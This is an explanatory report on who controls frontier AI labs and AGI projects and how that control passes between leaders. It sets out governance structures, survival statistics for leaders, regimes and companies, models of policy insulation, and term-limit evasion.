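# Leadership succession and the durability of control over AGI in states and firms

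## Who controls advanced AI and how control can pass to someone else

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. People disagree about whether the strongest models of late 2026 already fit that description, but several companies are openly trying to build it, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made AGI that benefits all of humanity its official mission. Frontier labs are the companies or projects that build the most capable models of their time. Their leaders will eventually change. Chief executives resign or are fired, founders die, and firms change owners or run out of money. If a state comes to run such a system, its leaders will change too, whether through the end of a president's term, a dictator's death or a coup. In AI governance, the topic of leadership succession covers what happens to the AI when the people at the top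 change.

Control over AGI means the practical power to decide what developers train the system to do, who may use it and whose instructions it follows. Succession is the transfer of that control from one person or group to another, by rule or by force. It can happen through an election or a hostile takeover, for example.

Much writing about AI risk uses "control" to mean people's ability to restrain the AI itself. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize this literature for seldom defining the word, and they define it broadly as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their subject is wider than succession, but two of their points apply to it. The first is that control exists at several levels at once. A shareholder who elects directors, a chief executive who approves a release and an engineer who starts a training run all have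 some control over the same model, and one of them can lose it while the others keep theirs. The second is that whoever sets the goals also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A new leader who cannot find out what the model is doing, or whose orders nobody carries out, has little control despite holding the title.

### What a holder of control has

A trained AI model is stored as a set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run it. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Someone handing over a model can therefore keep a copy, which is not possible with a factory. If a lab has already published the weights, no successor can recall them.

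Computers are harder to copy, and labs rent many of theirs. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure when it filed to sell shares to the public. Whoever took over Anthropic would take over those leases and depend on the lessors.

Control also depends on access credentials, the passwords and cryptographic keys that let a person open the weights, alter a training run or release a new version to users. Engineers usually use these credentials, rather than chief executives or presidents, so a leader's control depends in practice on authority over staff.

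The last right is to set the model's rules, including what it must refuse and whose wishes prevail when the company, a business customer and a user want different things. Legally, this right normally belongs to whoever runs the company, though it can be hard to tell who that is for a given decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt the release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, could recall no explicit requirement that such decisions at Anthropic go to the board.

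The differences between these things hardly matter while the same people hold all of them, but they can matter a great deal in a handover. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but that power was of little use without a workforce that would accept the decision.

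Lawyers sometimes deliberately separate the right to use an AI company's models from the power to appoint its directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the nonprofit parent a right to whatever models, research and staff time it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge. The nonprofit's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable, and the contract that provides this right can end only with the nonprofit's written consent. Under that wording, the nonprofit could give up its power to appoint the company's directors and still keep a right to use the models. Ownership can also be separated from control. In the opinion piece *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the campaigner Bracy (2026) points out that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the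 company's board.

### Who holds control in late 2026

Anthropic began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, but public investors did not gain control of it. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects four of its seven directors. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon and Google own stock in Anthropic and have large business dealings with it, but their shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

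OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% and that of staff and other investors at 47%, as of October 2025. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely oversee themselves. OpenAI has also taken the first step towards selling shares to the public. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported a filing in June 2026, with no date set for the sale.

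Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet said in its annual report for 2025 that founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held about 52.7% of the voting power, enough to elect the whole board and decide whether the company merges or is sold.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls the company alone. He has 61% of the votes with only about 13% of the stock, according to a shareholder proposal in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, from the Principles for Responsible Investment, a network of investors.

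Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Musk's SpaceX shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. The company's May *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left Musk's exact percentage blank but stated that he would control the outcome of shareholder votes.

Control varies among the main Chinese labs. At Alibaba, a listed company, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the directors. Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, which grew out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded. Moonshot is a start-up led by its founder, Yang Zhilin. All three labs have published the weights of important models, which limits what they or any successor can still control.

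Governments mostly use frontier models as customers, without holding the weights or employing the people who train them. Their power comes from law, which in an emergency can allow them to direct a private firm or take it over. Most legal powers are more routine. In China, a company must register a public chatbot with the internet regulator before launching it. In California, the attorney general supervises charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Under the 2025 memorandum, the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, and must pay for outside experts to review the deal. This gives the state time and information, but to stop a transfer the attorney general would probably have to go to court and rely on charity law.

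At three of the five American labs, founders can outvote everyone else, and at Anthropic they can on everything except the trust's four board seats. OpenAI is the exception. Shares with unequal votes have also become common well beyond AI. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that went public that year, the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

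### Entrenchment and caprice

A change of leadership can fail to happen because whoever holds control is entrenched, meaning that others find it hard or impossible to remove them. At Meta, if every other shareholder voted to replace Zuckerberg, the founder would still win by 61% to 39%. This need not be bad for the company or its users, but if Zuckerberg's judgment failed, the other shareholders could not correct it by voting.

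Control can also be capricious. Capricious control changes sharply in use depending on who holds it, without warning or due process. Suppose a state uses an AGI to handle tax and benefit claims. On the first evening in office, a new president has the engineers make it reject appeals from one region. No law has changed and nobody has had a hearing. The next president may reverse the order just as quickly, or target another region.

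Measures against one of these problems often worsen the other. If a leader is easy to remove, people can get rid of a bad one, but the AI's rules may also change more often. Making removal hard keeps the rules more stable, but it also keeps the leader in place, good or bad. Anthropic's plan to give its founders extra votes is an example. Two people familiar with the plan told reporters that it was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The extra votes would prevent investors who want quick profits from voting out a costly safety policy after a bad quarter, but they would also protect the founders if they dropped the policy themselves. The trust, which has five seats, is supposed to guard against that. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement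 was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

In Ritter's data, technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that entrenchment does good, because founders can demand extra votes when investors are eager to buy shares, so the companies with several classes may have been better to begin with. Three-year returns are also a poor guide to how someone would use a system as powerful as AGI over thirty years.

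Control can be both entrenched and capricious. A dictator for life can change course every week, and may do so more freely than an elected leader because nobody can threaten dismissal. Fixed terms, open procedures and oversight by courts can keep both problems small, because they bind whoever holds the office. But rules can also entrench control. If the first people to control an AGI fixed its values so firmly that no later government could revise them, they would in a sense keep ruling after their deaths. This outcome is usually called lock-in, which means that some values or rulers stay in place for a very long time with little chance of reversal.

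### Four questions about any transfer

Elections, coups, bankruptcies and forced sales have little in common on the surface. The same four questions make them comparable.

1. What triggers the transfer, and can the holder block it? Nobody can block a death. Page and Brin can block a sale of Alphabet. Other triggers fail for reasons that have little to do with the holder's merits: Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued to oust Altman from its leadership, and a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late.

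2. Who picks the successor? It may be the predecessor, a standing body such as OpenAI's Foundation, the voters, a buyer, or whoever wins a fight. The formal answer sometimes only moves the problem. SpaceX's board would appoint the next chief executive, but Musk's ten-vote shares elect most of the board, so a good deal depends on what becomes of those shares when Musk sells them or dies.

3. How much warning is there? Altman's dismissal came abruptly, whereas a sale of OpenAI would come with at least the 21 days that California secured. Notice lets staff, customers and regulators prepare. It also gives a departing holder time to copy the weights, change the credentials or retrain the model to favor a chosen heir, so more warning is not always safer.

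4. Which of the predecessor's commitments bind the successor? A chief executive's public promise binds nobody who comes after. Contracts and charters hold until someone with the right to amend them does so, and OpenAI's memorandum with California can end only if both sides agree in writing. AI adds a case with no good parallel in older institutions. Rules that a lab has trained into a model go on shaping its behavior after the people who chose them have left, at least until a successor with enough computers and willing engineers trains them out again.

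## How long leaders and organizations last in states and in firms

Some triggers for a change of control go off every few years and others almost never. Statisticians measure this with the hazard rate, the chance that a leader or organization still in place now will be gone within the next year. If the hazard rate h stays the same from year to year, the chance of still being in place after T years is

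S(T) = (1 − h)^T

because the holder has to get through every year in turn. Suppose 12% of chief executives leave each year, which is close to the recent figure for large American companies. A given chief executive then has a chance of 0.88 multiplied by itself five times, or about 53%, of lasting five years, and a 28% chance of lasting ten. The half-life, meaning the time by which half of a group has gone, is 5.4 years.

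Researchers often prefer the continuous form, S(T) = e^(−hT), which allows a departure at any moment instead of only once a year. The rate h is slightly higher than the yearly percentage for the same risk, so a yearly loss of 12% corresponds to a rate of 0.128. Using 0.12 in the continuous formula by mistake gives a five-year survival probability of 55% instead of 53%.

Neither formula suits an American president, whose risk of losing office is low between inaugurations and high on inauguration day, a date known years ahead. Little except death, resignation or removal by Congress ends a term early. Because inaugurations come every four years, a five-year AGI program under presidential control would certainly include one, though the same person might win again. A chief executive with a 12% annual hazard rate has a roughly even chance of staying in the job for those five years.

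A leader can usually lose office in several ways, each with its own hazard rate. The chance of staying in office for a year is the product of the chances of escaping each one, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) and so on. In the continuous form, the rates add. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, records 3,025 spells in power in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. The average spell was 1,523 days, for a total of about 12,600 years in power. Dividing the exits of each type by that total gives 15.5 regular departures per hundred years in power, through elections, term limits or retirement. Irregular removals, mostly coups, revolts and assassinations, add 4.6. Death and illness add 2.0, and removal by a foreign state adds 0.6. The total is about 23 per hundred years, which implies a 20% chance of losing office within any one year.

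On these figures, the average stay would have been only about a year longer if nobody had ever removed a leader irregularly. Countries differ widely from this average, and the calculation assumes that the ways of leaving office don't affect each other, which they clearly do. News that a ruler is seriously ill can set off a coup, and a leader who abolishes elections is more likely to grow old in office.

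### Presidents, dictators and chief executives

The Archigos dataset records whoever actually held power. In most parliamentary systems that is the prime minister, in presidential systems the president, and in communist states usually the party chairman. Rafael Trujillo was not president of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, but Archigos lists him as the country's ruler throughout.

The median spell in office for these leaders was 729 days, less than half the average. If the risk of losing office had stayed constant over time, the median would have been about 69% of the average, or close to three years. So the data contain more quick exits and more very long reigns than a constant risk would produce, and 5% of leaders stayed for over 16 years. Part of the reason is that the dataset mixes very different political systems. The blog post *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life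 of Regimes* (2012) separated them by combining Archigos with Polity, a dataset on how countries choose and constrain their rulers. Half of the leaders chosen in competitive elections had left office within about two years, compared with about twelve years for absolute monarchs. The post cites half-lives close to the monarchs' for Chinese emperors (ten years) and Roman emperors (eleven).

Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *New Data Set* that leaders of modern dictatorships last an average of about seven years before being ousted. The risk depends heavily on the type of regime. About 5% of ruling monarchs lose power in a given year, compared with 16% to 20% of leaders in military regimes. These figures leave out natural deaths and foreign invasions, so they understate how often leaders change.

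How a leader came to power also affects the risk. Goemans and colleagues found that leaders who took office irregularly were over three times as likely to lose it irregularly. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, argue that this lumps together two kinds of dictator. One who overthrows an entire regime, for example at the head of a rebel army, shows every rival the strength of the supporting coalition much more clearly than one who emerges from a reshuffle inside the ruling clique. Sudduth and Bell estimate that dictators who overthrew a regime are three to five times less likely to be forced out. The protection wears off as alliances shift, and it does little against an assassin. These dictators therefore start with a low hazard rate that rises later, the opposite of what one would expect if time in office always strengthened a ruler.

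Leaders who unlawfully extended their own rule stayed in power for another 10.8 years on average, while leaders who came in through a coup lasted 5.4, according to the dissertation draft *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*. The comparison is biased in favor of the first group, because a leader who manages to cancel a term limit has usually already gained control of the army and the courts.

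Chief executives of large companies last about as long as dictators do before being ousted, and much longer than the typical elected leader. In 2025, 59 chief executives, or just under 12%, left companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American firms, according to Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*. Across all the stock indices the firm follows, 234 left, the most it has recorded, and their average tenure was 7.1 years, down from 8.3 in 2021.

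Russell Reynolds, which sells succession advice to boards, presented high turnover and shrinking tenures as a lasting change in its report. But the firm's *Global CEO Turnover Index*, by O'Kelley and Combe, counted only 101 departures in the next six months, the first half of 2026. That was the fewest in the first half of any year since the count began nine years ago, and the average tenure of those leaving jumped to 9.0 years. Most of the fall in departures came from Japan. In the S&P 500, 30 chief executives left in the half-year, a pace that would again put the yearly rate at about 12%.

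The yearly departure rate is a better guide than the average tenure of those who leave, which depends on a small number of cases. If nineteen departing chief executives have served eight years each and a founder retires after forty, the average rises from 8 to 9.6 years. The 11.8-year average reported by Brady (2026) covers only chief executives who left S&P 500 companies in the first quarter of 2026.

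These swings also make it hard to tell how much ownership matters. In 2025 the chief executives leaving companies in Euronext, an index of continental European firms, had served 10.3 years on average, compared with 6.4 in London's FTSE 100, but in the first half of 2026 the averages were almost equal, at 12.4 and 12.5 years. Russell Reynolds attributed the 2025 gap to the large family and state shareholdings on the continent, which shield managers from impatient investors. That explanation is plausible, and it would matter for labs whose founders control the votes.

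### Ruling groups and the rules they work under

The same group may stay in power when its leader is replaced. For decades, Mexico had a new president every six years, always from the same party. Geddes and colleagues therefore define an autocratic regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. A regime ends when that group changes, even if another dictatorship follows. Iran stayed autocratic when clerics replaced the Shah in 1979, but they count two regimes in their dataset because the clerics were a different group with its own way of choosing leaders.

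Under this definition, there were 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million inhabitants. The median regime lasted 14 years. Only about 45% of leadership changes brought the regime down, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Monarchies fell at a rate of about 2% a year and military regimes at about 13%. Personalist regimes, in which one person controls policy and appointments, had a median life of only eight years, the same as military regimes. In personalist regimes, the leader and the ruling group tend to lose power together because no party or officer corps is ready to replace the leader.

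Democracies last a little longer than the median autocratic regime. The half-life post puts the half-life of competitive elections at about 17 years, long enough for several leaders to hold office. The half-life of an absolute monarchy is about 32 years, and one king can easily reign for a third of that time. Someone negotiating over AGI with a monarch would therefore deal with the same person for a long time, while an agreement with a democracy would have to be kept by a series of later leaders who did not sign it.

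Whether control over AGI lasts in a state depends partly on the country's constitution. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions adopted since 1789. It counts a constitution as dead when a government formally suspends it or replaces it without following the constitution's amendment procedure. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median life at nineteen years.

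In the blog post *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins reports that the death rate of constitutions climbs to about 27 per thousand a year at age fifteen, then falls to about 20 per thousand by age fifty. These rates are too low to fit the nineteen-year median lifespan, because if the risk never exceeded 2.7% a year, at least 59% of constitutions would reach age nineteen. The pattern of rising and then falling risk is probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

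Constitutions and ruling groups do not always change together. Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution outlived the Chilean dictatorship, with large amendments, while the Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions under governments that stayed authoritarian almost throughout. Elkins and colleagues see ambitious executives as the main threat to a constitution, especially in a war or another crisis. They found that an easy amendment procedure helps a constitution last longer, because a leader who can change the text legally has less reason to discard it. This is a problem for anyone who wants a constitution to bind later controllers of an AGI, since their power to rewrite the parts they dislike may be the reason it survives.

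In a firm, the ruling group is the people who can appoint and dismiss the board. At a company with scattered shareholders, the most common way for that whole group to change at once is a merger or acquisition. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45% of company "deaths" in the data described below, which, given the overall death rate, means that about 3% of listed companies end this way each year. For autocratic regimes, a median life of 14 years corresponds to almost 5% ending each year. The corporate figure understates how often control is lost, because it leaves out cases where investors win board seats or buy a controlling stake without absorbing the company.

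A company whose founder holds a majority of the votes resembles a personalist regime in that the chief executive and the ruling group are largely the same person. If Zuckerberg sold enough Meta shares to lose his majority, both the chief executive and the ruling group could change within months. Anthropic's founders pool their votes, so one of them could leave while the others kept control.

### States and companies as organizations

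States last longer than anything else in this comparison. Fazal notes in *State Death* that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, a loss of less than 0.4% a year. Violent takeovers of whole states have become rare since 1945. Fazal attributes this to an international norm against conquest that the United States has upheld, and warns that such takeovers could return if American power or preferences shifted.

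The effect of the norm is uncertain. A newer book by Lemke, reviewed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), also covers territories without international recognition, such as Somaliland. After 1945, death rates seem to have fallen more for those territories than for recognized states. That is a strange result if recognition protects countries, though recognized states may have had less room for improvement.

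States can also break up with little or no outside conquest. Geddes and colleagues point out that five of the 16 communist countries that existed in 1988, including the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, were gone within a few years. Unlike a change of president, a breakup may leave several successor governments claiming the same data centers and engineers.

Companies are far less durable. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the Compustat database and as dead when it stopped. Among the companies that died by the end of the study, the half-life was about seven years. That figure makes company lives look too short because it leaves out the thousands that were still alive.

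To include them, the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the share of companies still under observation at each age that survive that year, then multiplies the shares together. This is the formula S(T) with a separate hazard rate for each year of age. The half-life was about 10.5 years, and the risk of death was nearly the same at every age. At a constant rate of about 10% a year, only one company in 22,000 would survive to age 100. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that some Japanese and European firms have lasted for centuries, so the constant rate probably fails for very old firms.

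Boston Consulting Group's *Die Another Day* (2015) put the chance that a listed American company would disappear within five years at 32%, up from 5% fifty years earlier. The recent figure equals about 7% a year, close to the result of Daepp and colleagues. The 5% figure is doubtful because Compustat, the database both studies used, records hardly any company deaths before 1975. Daepp and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the early data.

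The table converts the main figures into one measure, on the simplifying assumption that each hazard rate stays constant.

| What has to last | Figure in the data | Chance of lasting ten years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leader | 23 exits per 100 years in power | 10% | Goemans and colleagues |
| Dictator, counting only ousters | 7 years on average | 24% | Geddes and colleagues |
| Chief executive in the S&P 500 | 12% leave each year | 28% | Russell Reynolds Associates |
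| Military or personalist regime | median of 8 years | 42% | Geddes and colleagues |
| Autocratic regime of any type | median of 14 years | 61% | Geddes and colleagues |
| Constitution | median of 19 years | 69% | Elkins and colleagues |
| Listed company | half-life of 10.5 years | 52% | Daepp and colleagues |
| State | nearly half gone since 1816 | 96% | Fazal |

A government that took over an AGI project would almost certainly still exist ten years later, though probably under a different leader. A typical listed company has only about an even chance of surviving that long as a separate business, and its chief executive is likely to leave sooner.

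### How well the averages fit AI labs

"Death" is often a misleading word for the end of a listed company, because many of the companies counted as dead have merged with another. Bankruptcy and liquidation accounted for only 8% of the deaths that Daepp and colleagues recorded, or about half a percent of listed companies a year. Mergers were far more common, even if some failures are hidden among the companies that left the stock market for other reasons. After a merger, the staff, contracts and machines usually carry over to the new owner. Google DeepMind and xAI, for example, both still build models inside their parent companies. For control over AGI, the end of a lab's independence would matter mainly because it changes who gives the orders.

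Most of the main labs are also outside the populations used to calculate these averages. OpenAI and Moonshot are still private. Anthropic has been on the stock market for about two weeks, and Daepp and colleagues found fewer deaths in the first few years after listing than a constant rate predicts. One explanation is that newly listed companies can live for a while on the money from selling shares, and the weaker ones fail once they have spent it. Companies that were large when they entered the database also lived longer. Both findings suggest that a big, newly listed lab is safer than average for now, but they don't show that it will remain so. Anthropic has raised a great deal of money, but it has to pay for its leases whether or not its revenue keeps growing.

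The 12% rate is probably too high an estimate for the people in charge. Boards in the technology sector replaced 20 chief executives in 2025, down from a record 40 in 2024. A Russell Reynolds consultant said many boards hesitated to risk a handover while money was pouring in. A founder with most of the votes is even harder to replace, although founders do lose their posts.

However, the more labs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will change leaders. If each of the five main American labs had a 12% chance of losing its leader every year, the chance that all five leaders would still be there after five years would be 0.88 to the power of 25, or about 4%. If the annual chance were only 4%, which is a guess at how secure a founder might be, the chance that all five would remain would rise to about 36%, still leaving a 64% chance that at least one lab would have a new leader.

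That calculation treats the five labs as independent, but they depend on the same investors and many of the same suppliers, and a collapse in AI spending would hurt them all. Shared risks make it more likely that several leaders leave at once, and also more likely that none do.

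## Elections and term limits

A new American president takes command of the whole executive branch at noon on January 20, including classified programs such as secret weapons projects. If the government were running an AGI project by then, the new president could give its staff orders that afternoon. The new president also inherits the predecessor's executive orders and can cancel them with a signature.

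After an election, statutes remain in force until Congress changes them. Contracts bind the government rather than the official who signed them, though federal contracts usually let the government end them early and pay compensation. Private labs keep their owners, directors and model weights. What the winner gains therefore depends on how the government obtained its AGI. The winner takes over nearly everything if government employees train the model on government computers, but gets only a customer's rights and any legal powers over the company if the government buys access.

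The outgoing president keeps full command until the inauguration, about eleven weeks after the election (76 days in 2024–25 and 74 days in 2028–29). During the last transition, OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1 on December 5 and announced a much stronger successor, o3, on December 20. On inauguration day, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which roughly matched o1. Progress has sped up since. If a measure of capability doubles every six months, it grows by about a third in 74 days, and if it doubles every three months, by about three-quarters. The system a new president takes over could therefore be noticeably stronger than the one described in a November briefing. A defeated government could also start a training run after the election and finish it before leaving office.

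Britain held a general election on July 4, 2024, and Keir Starmer became prime minister the next day. With a transition that short, a losing government that controlled AGI would have hardly any time to misuse it, but the winner would have little time to learn how it works before taking over.

### Binding a successor, or refusing to have one

A government that expects to lose an election can try to protect its policies in advance, a strategy called policy insulation. The political scientist Terry Moe made the best-known version of this argument, and *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) turned it into a mathematical model. Moe argues that because opponents will one day inherit the agencies a government creates, the government writes detailed statutes, gives decisions to professionals who guard their independence, limits political oversight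 and gives the courts a larger role. However, rules that stop an opponent from redirecting an agency also stop its creators from running it well.

A case with two periods shows when the price is worth paying. A party in office has a program worth 1 in each period and will win the next election with probability p. If it loses, its opponents scrap the program. An unprotected program is thus worth 1 now and, on average, p later. Insulation reduces its value to α in each period, with α below 1, but the program then survives whoever wins. Insulating pays when

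2α > 1 + p

If insulation reduces the program's value by a fifth (α = 0.8), the party should insulate whenever its chance of winning is below 60%. At a 30% chance, it gets 1.6 with insulation and 1.3 without. At 80%, it gets 1.6 with insulation and 1.8 without. If insulation reduces the program's value by half or more, the party never gains from it.

In de Figueiredo's model, groups compete for power indefinitely, but weakness has much the same effect. When insulating policies from opponents has moderate drawbacks, only the group that seldom wins will do it. Moe had attributed insulation to uncertainty itself, and his examples were environmentalists and consumer groups, who rarely held power and had strong reason to protect their gains.

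Repeated elections also allow a truce, in which each side leaves the other's program alone and expects the same in return. Suppose each side gets β in every period when both programs are running, and a side that breaks the truce loses it forever. A party that wins each election with probability γ will keep the truce if

β ≥ 1 − δ + δγ

where δ is the weight it puts on the next period relative to the current one. With δ at 0.9, two evenly matched parties need a β of at least 0.55. A party that wins four elections in five needs 0.82, since it has less to fear from retaliation. American tariffs before 1934 fit this pattern, according to de Figueiredo. From 1871 to 1931, Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of 30 Congresses and Democrats in five, and tariffs rose and fell with the party in power. It is a single case, chosen to illustrate the model, so it is weak support.

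A party can also try not to lose. Suppose it can raise its chance of staying in office from p to q by spending c, for example on harassing its opponents or bending the election rules. If the program will be worth V in the second period, this pays when

(q − p)V > c

If the value of controlling an ordinary program, V, is 1, raising a party's chance of winning the election by ten percentage points is worth only 0.1. The same increase is worth 1 for an AGI that will be ten times as valuable after the election as before it, which may justify risks that no party would take for the sake of a tariff.

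Insulation can weaken this temptation. Suppose V = 10 and the party has an even chance of winning, which cheating raises to 60% but which also reduces its payoff by 0.5. Without insulation, playing fair gives the party 6 and cheating gives it 6.5. Insulation that preserves 80% of the value gives it 8.8, but insulation that preserves only 55% gives it about 6.1, less than cheating does. So a party that trusts the law to protect most of what it cares about has less reason to cling to office. That trust is easier to sustain in the United States, where repealing a statute is hard, than in a parliamentary system, where the next majority can repeal an insulating law like any other.

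### The reversal of US AI policy

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, had no such protection. Among other things, it required companies training the largest models to report their plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on inauguration day, less than fifteen months later, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He rescinded 78 Biden orders and memoranda that day, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which rescinded more in March. Congress received formal notice eight weeks after the revocation, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

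Some of Biden's policy outlasted the order. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security and competitiveness. The center continued testing models with OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump's 78 rescissions also left out Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Trump told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to cancel.

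An office with staff and useful work is evidently harder to abolish than an executive order, though a new government can give it a different purpose. A statute would have offered more protection, but Biden would have needed votes from Republicans, who had controlled the House since January 2023. In de Figueiredo's model, each group has a chance to insulate its program when it first takes power, but many real governments don't get that chance. A successor taking office in January 2029 could revoke Trump's June 2026 order on early access to new models just as easily.

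The midterm elections of November 2026 transfer much less control than a presidential election does. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. They will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas, withhold funding and block bills, but Trump will still control the agencies and any classified AI programs. A new AI law will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Before the vote, the policy writer Leicht argued in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that the best time to pass AI legislation would be right after the midterms, before the next primaries made compromise difficult again. A law passed then would have the consent of both parties, so a later majority would probably be less inclined to repeal it.

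The parties start far apart, however. Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* puts the average Democrat at −31.1 and the average Republican at +34.1 on a scale from −100 (maximum regulation of AI) to +100 (minimum). Penta devised the scale, and the exact numbers mean little. But if the gap is anywhere near that wide, a shared policy would be worth little to either party, which in the model means that β is low and a truce is unlikely to hold.

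### What leaders do when their terms run out

Under a term limit, a leader knows years in advance when control will end and can use that time to find a way around the limit. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examines 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's final term was due to expire between 2000 and 2018. It reports 60 attempts to get around the limit, about one for every four cases. The paper's text puts the rate higher, at a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms and about half of those outside the strongest democracies. Forty of the 60 attempts succeeded.

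| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Persuade the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a placeholder president | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election. Of the 40 proposed amendments, all 16 that would have abolished the limit passed, but only nine of the 24 more modest ones did. This is probably because presidents strong enough to abolish the limit try to do so, while weaker ones ask for one more term and often fail.

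When presidents' attempts to stay past their term limits failed, public opposition was usually the reason. In Burkina Faso, protesters burned the parliament. Versteeg and colleagues found only one national court that stopped an attempt, Colombia's Constitutional Court, which blocked a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010. Courts helped the president stay in 30% of the successful attempts.

The two-thirds success rate probably overstates how often leaders who would like to stay in office manage to do so. When a plan never became a formal proposal, Versteeg and colleagues counted it only if the president took concrete steps and the idea caused serious unrest. They included Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who withdrew a bill the day before it was due in parliament, but a president who asked a few allies, was told no and retired would not appear in the data.

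Leaders have continued to evade term limits. Grothe and Vaughan (2026), in *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a report for the democracy group Freedom House, count at least 36 countries whose current head of state has changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change. This count covers sitting leaders rather than attempts, so it cannot show whether evasion succeeds more often than before. In 2025 alone, presidents in six countries cleared the way to stay in office longer, among them Nayib Bukele of El Salvador, whose allies in the legislature abolished term limits. More than 85% of the presidents trying to extend their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free". Grothe and Vaughan also describe a failed attempt that reflects better on courts. When President Macky Sall of Senegal tried to postpone the election of February 2024, the Constitutional Council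 ruled against the delay and the country voted in March. Civil society was also pushing back hard, so the ruling may not be the only reason the attempt failed.

In Africa, ten of the fourteen leaders who evaded term limits had come to power through a coup, a civil conflict or military support, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024). This differs from the global data, and the difference may be partly due to definitions, because a general who seizes power and then wins an election could be counted as having come to power by force or by election.

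Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, suggest making term limits easier to accept by letting leaders return after a term out of office. They argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey such a rule, and that other politicians can build up their own support in the meantime. Vladimir Putin's break from the presidency did little to strengthen anyone else because he kept control throughout. He became prime minister in 2008, returned as president in 2012 and in 2020 secured amendments that could allow him to stay until 2036. With an AGI, a temporary exit would work as intended only if the departing leader really gave up the access credentials and any copy of the weights.

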